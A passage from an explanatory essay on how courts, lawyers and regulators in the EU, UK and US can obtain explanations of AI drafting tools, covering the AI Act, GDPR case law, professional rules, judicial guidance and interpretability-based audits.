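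Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the Act does not settle how faithfully an explanation must reflect the system's internal behaviour, so a tribunal might pass on the model's own account, which may be unfaithful. They favour judging the right to an explanation by whether it helps litigants contest decisions in practice. By that standard, the tribunal should describe what the tool did and admit that it doesn't know why the model made the mistake.

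The manufacturer may not be able to use Article 86. The article refers to an "affected person", which the Act does not define, so a company would first have to argue that it qualifies. Litigants will also probably have to wait until December 2027, because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, even though it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed requirements.

### The GDPR after SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

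The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, so the pump manufacturer could not rely on it unless the business was one person trading in their own name. An individual in a similar dispute could rely on Article 22, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) would also entitle them to meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision.

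The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most court tools. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that the right would cover only a "robot judge", while courts mostly use AI to assist human judges. In a Dutch pilot, for example, a language model helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases.

The Court of Justice read Article 22 more broadly in the SCHUFA case (2023), holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret. It argued that the bank made the decision and that it only supplied the score. If the Court had accepted that argument, neither company would have owed her a full explanation,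 since the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

A litigant might use the same argument against a tribunal whose judges almost always adopted the tool's recommendation. Applying it to a tribunal would be new, because SCHUFA concerned contracts with private companies. EU countries can also limit data rights to protect court proceedings, and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

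In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

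This ruling requires a true explanation, since it refers to the principles *actually* applied, but the explanation need not come from inside the model. The Court suggests a counterfactual test, which needs only inputs and outputs. A company could use interpretability tools to check its explanation before sending it. Sending the customer only a list of features and their strengths would be much the same mistake as sending her a formula.

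The Court also held that a company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Authorities and courts could handle an expert finding about a model's internals the same way.

The July 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR. A proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22, but it does not seem to have become law. Britain has already replaced its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A judge who signed drafts without reading them might not count as meaningfully involved, and the evidence would again be about what the judge did.

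### What lawyers must check

Lawyers' duties concern the document they file. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The factual claims must have supporting evidence, or be likely to have it after further investigation. If the rival's lawyer wrote that the rival had reverse-engineered the pump, the court would ask what in the file supported this, whether a model, a trainee or the lawyer had made the mistake.

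The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's ethical rules to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they do not have to become experts in the technology. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread all of them after testing the tool on a smaller sample and finding its summaries accurate. The opinion accepts a small validation study in place of some checking, and does not mention evidence about the model's internals.

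The opinion also requires lawyers to protect clients' secrets, and to consult a client if a tool's output will influence an important decision in the case, such as whether to settle. Lawyers could do both without knowing which of the model's features were active.

The English High Court took a similar approach in its joint ruling on Ayinde and Al-Haroun (2025), two cases in which lawyers had relied on invented authorities. In Al-Haroun, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It added that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical steps to make sure this happens. Possible penalties range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

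A lawyer comes closest to needing internal evidence when choosing a tool. A vendor might advertise a detector that uses the model's activations to flag doubtful citations. A competent lawyer would ask for test results showing how many false citations the detector misses, and would still have to look up the cases.

### What guidance tells judges

The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything they issue in their own name. It warns that public chatbots are poor at legal analysis and unreliable for research that the judge cannot check. It also says that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A litigant might therefore never learn that a tool wrote the first draft, which is a bigger obstacle to a challenge than the secrecy of the model's weights.

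Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns judges not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and tells users to verify its output. That same month, two federal judges withdrew orders that staff had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The order from Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, named parties who were not in the case and relied on statements that were not in the record. Both judges later said the drafts had been released before their usual review, and both tightened that review in response.

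California, where Los Angeles is testing its drafting tool, gave courts that allow generative AI until December 2025 to adopt policies on its use. The policies must cover confidentiality, bias and checking for errors, but need not cover how the model works internally.

The Council of Europe's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) calls for data processing methods to be accessible and understandable, and for external audits. It describes complete technical transparency, such as publishing source code, as one option, but acknowledges that trade secrets may prevent this. As an alternative, it suggests explaining in plain language how the system produces results, how well it performs and what errors to expect. It also suggests that independent experts could certify systems. The charter is not binding and predates the language models that courts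 now use, so it does not settle whether a certifier should examine a model's activations.

### Who can open the model

The model's developer, the legal tool's vendor and the court are usually all involved in producing a draft like the pump tribunal's. An audit of feature K requires the model's weights and a set of realistic case files, but none of the three normally has permission to use both.

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
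|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights and activations | Permission to keep or study the case file |
| Legal vendor | Instructions to the model, search tool and logs | Weights, unless it runs an open model |
| Court or law firm | Case file, draft and edits | Weights, and often the vendor's instructions |
| Litigant | Its own filings and the ruling | Nearly everything else |

A vendor that runs an open model such as Qwen or Gemma can most easily produce interpretability evidence, because it can record activations itself and may be able to use published sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Vendors that rent access to a commercial model receive only text and perhaps some probabilities.

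Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation of what they can and cannot do. For a high-risk tool, Article 25(4) requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and "technical access" that the vendor needs to comply. The agreement could include white-box access, but a vendor can meet Articles 13 and 14 without it, so a developer would have a good argument for refusing.

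The July amendments strengthened a related duty. If a court or company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, warn about known failures and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could include this restriction in its terms of use, and a court that still used the chatbot to draft rulings would then take on the provider's duties without being entitled to the company's help.

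Regulators have more power than customers, but they also have to start with evidence from outside the model. National authorities can demand a vendor's documentation and its training and test data. They can see source code only if it is necessary for assessing compliance and if tests and audits based on the other material have proved insufficient. The Act does not specify whether a request for source code would cover weights. An authority also cannot use these powers to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

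The European Commission's AI Office gained wide investigative powers in July, including the power to order access to an AI system and to appoint outside experts. But the European Union left supervision of AI systems for the administration of justice to national authorities, even when one company built both the model and the tool. The Office can still evaluate general-purpose models themselves, and may request access to them, when a developer's documents are not enough or a model may pose a systemic risk. This is the clearest public route to a model's internals. However, these evaluations check whether the developer has met its own duties, so they would be a very indirect way to find out why one tribunal's draft was wrong.

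### The case for private audits and certification

Even if the law does not require internal evidence, customers and insurers might. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that mechanistic interpretability could provide the evidence for private audits, certificates, insurance and purchasing rules. They want developers to build models with this in mind, using separable components, records auditors can trace, and designs that make it easy to change one part and measure the effect. A certifier could then run the same intervention tests on each new version.

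Rare errors give this proposal its best support. Suppose a tool makes a disastrous mistake in one case out of 10,000. A vendor that tested 1,000 files would probably see none. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 representative files without a single error:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

Few vendors could assemble that many trade-secret files with agreed answers. An auditor with white-box access could strengthen a suspicious feature, see which mistakes resulted, and look for realistic files that activated the feature strongly enough to cause the same mistakes. This might reveal an error that random testing would miss.

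One audit of a model's internals could also serve many customers. Hundreds of legal products may rely on the same few models, and each vendor now has to discover the same weaknesses separately. A trusted auditor could examine a model under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results without exposing the weights. Courts could insist on a certificate from the auditor before buying a tool, which would give developers a commercial reason to allow access that the law does not require.

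### What validation, records and review already provide

A certificate for a model would not cover the tool a court buys. The vendor adds instructions, a search system and sometimes further training, any of which can create or remove the pump error. The European Commission recognises this problem in classifying court systems, and tells vendors to assess the combined system because its joint outputs may influence the decision. A validation study of the finished tool directly measures the combined effect of the model and the vendor's additions.

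Rare errors are hard for internal audits too. The auditor in the invented audit of K had 40 false findings to study. With one error in 10,000 files, the auditor would have almost none. The auditor could search for dangerous features, but finding none would prove little, because an SAE may not have a feature for the distinction that matters. If the search did turn up files that caused the error, the auditor could add them to the validation study. The vendor could then fix and retest the tool without certifying anything about its features.

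Sengupta and colleagues admit several of these difficulties. Mechanistic work takes a lot of computing power and expert labour, and current tools do not scale to the largest models. They also warn that "explanation theater", a persuasive story about a model that fails under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence. Their own suggestion that auditors check whether circuits for detecting bias activate appropriately across demographic groups could easily have this effect. A model could pass this check and still discriminate, because activity alone doesn't show an effect on the answer. Paired files would test for discrimination directly.

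Insurers would have a similar problem, because they set prices from the frequency and cost of past losses, and no one seems to have shown that any circuit measurement predicts claims against legal tools. An insurer could learn more from a vendor's error rate, its record of complaints and whether its customers check drafts before using them.

Human review is the weakest of the cheaper safeguards, as the two withdrawn federal orders show. Internal evidence would not have prevented their release, because nobody completed the review in which they might have read a warning. A log of who had opened the draft and the file could have prevented it.

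A court has the most influence over a vendor before it buys. It could require a validation study on files like its own, complete logs, and advance notice before the vendor changes the model. It could also reserve the right to have an independent expert test the model's internals on the developer's computers if an error kept recurring and ordinary testing could not explain it. The vendor would need the developer's agreement to offer that last term, and most courts would probably never need to use it.
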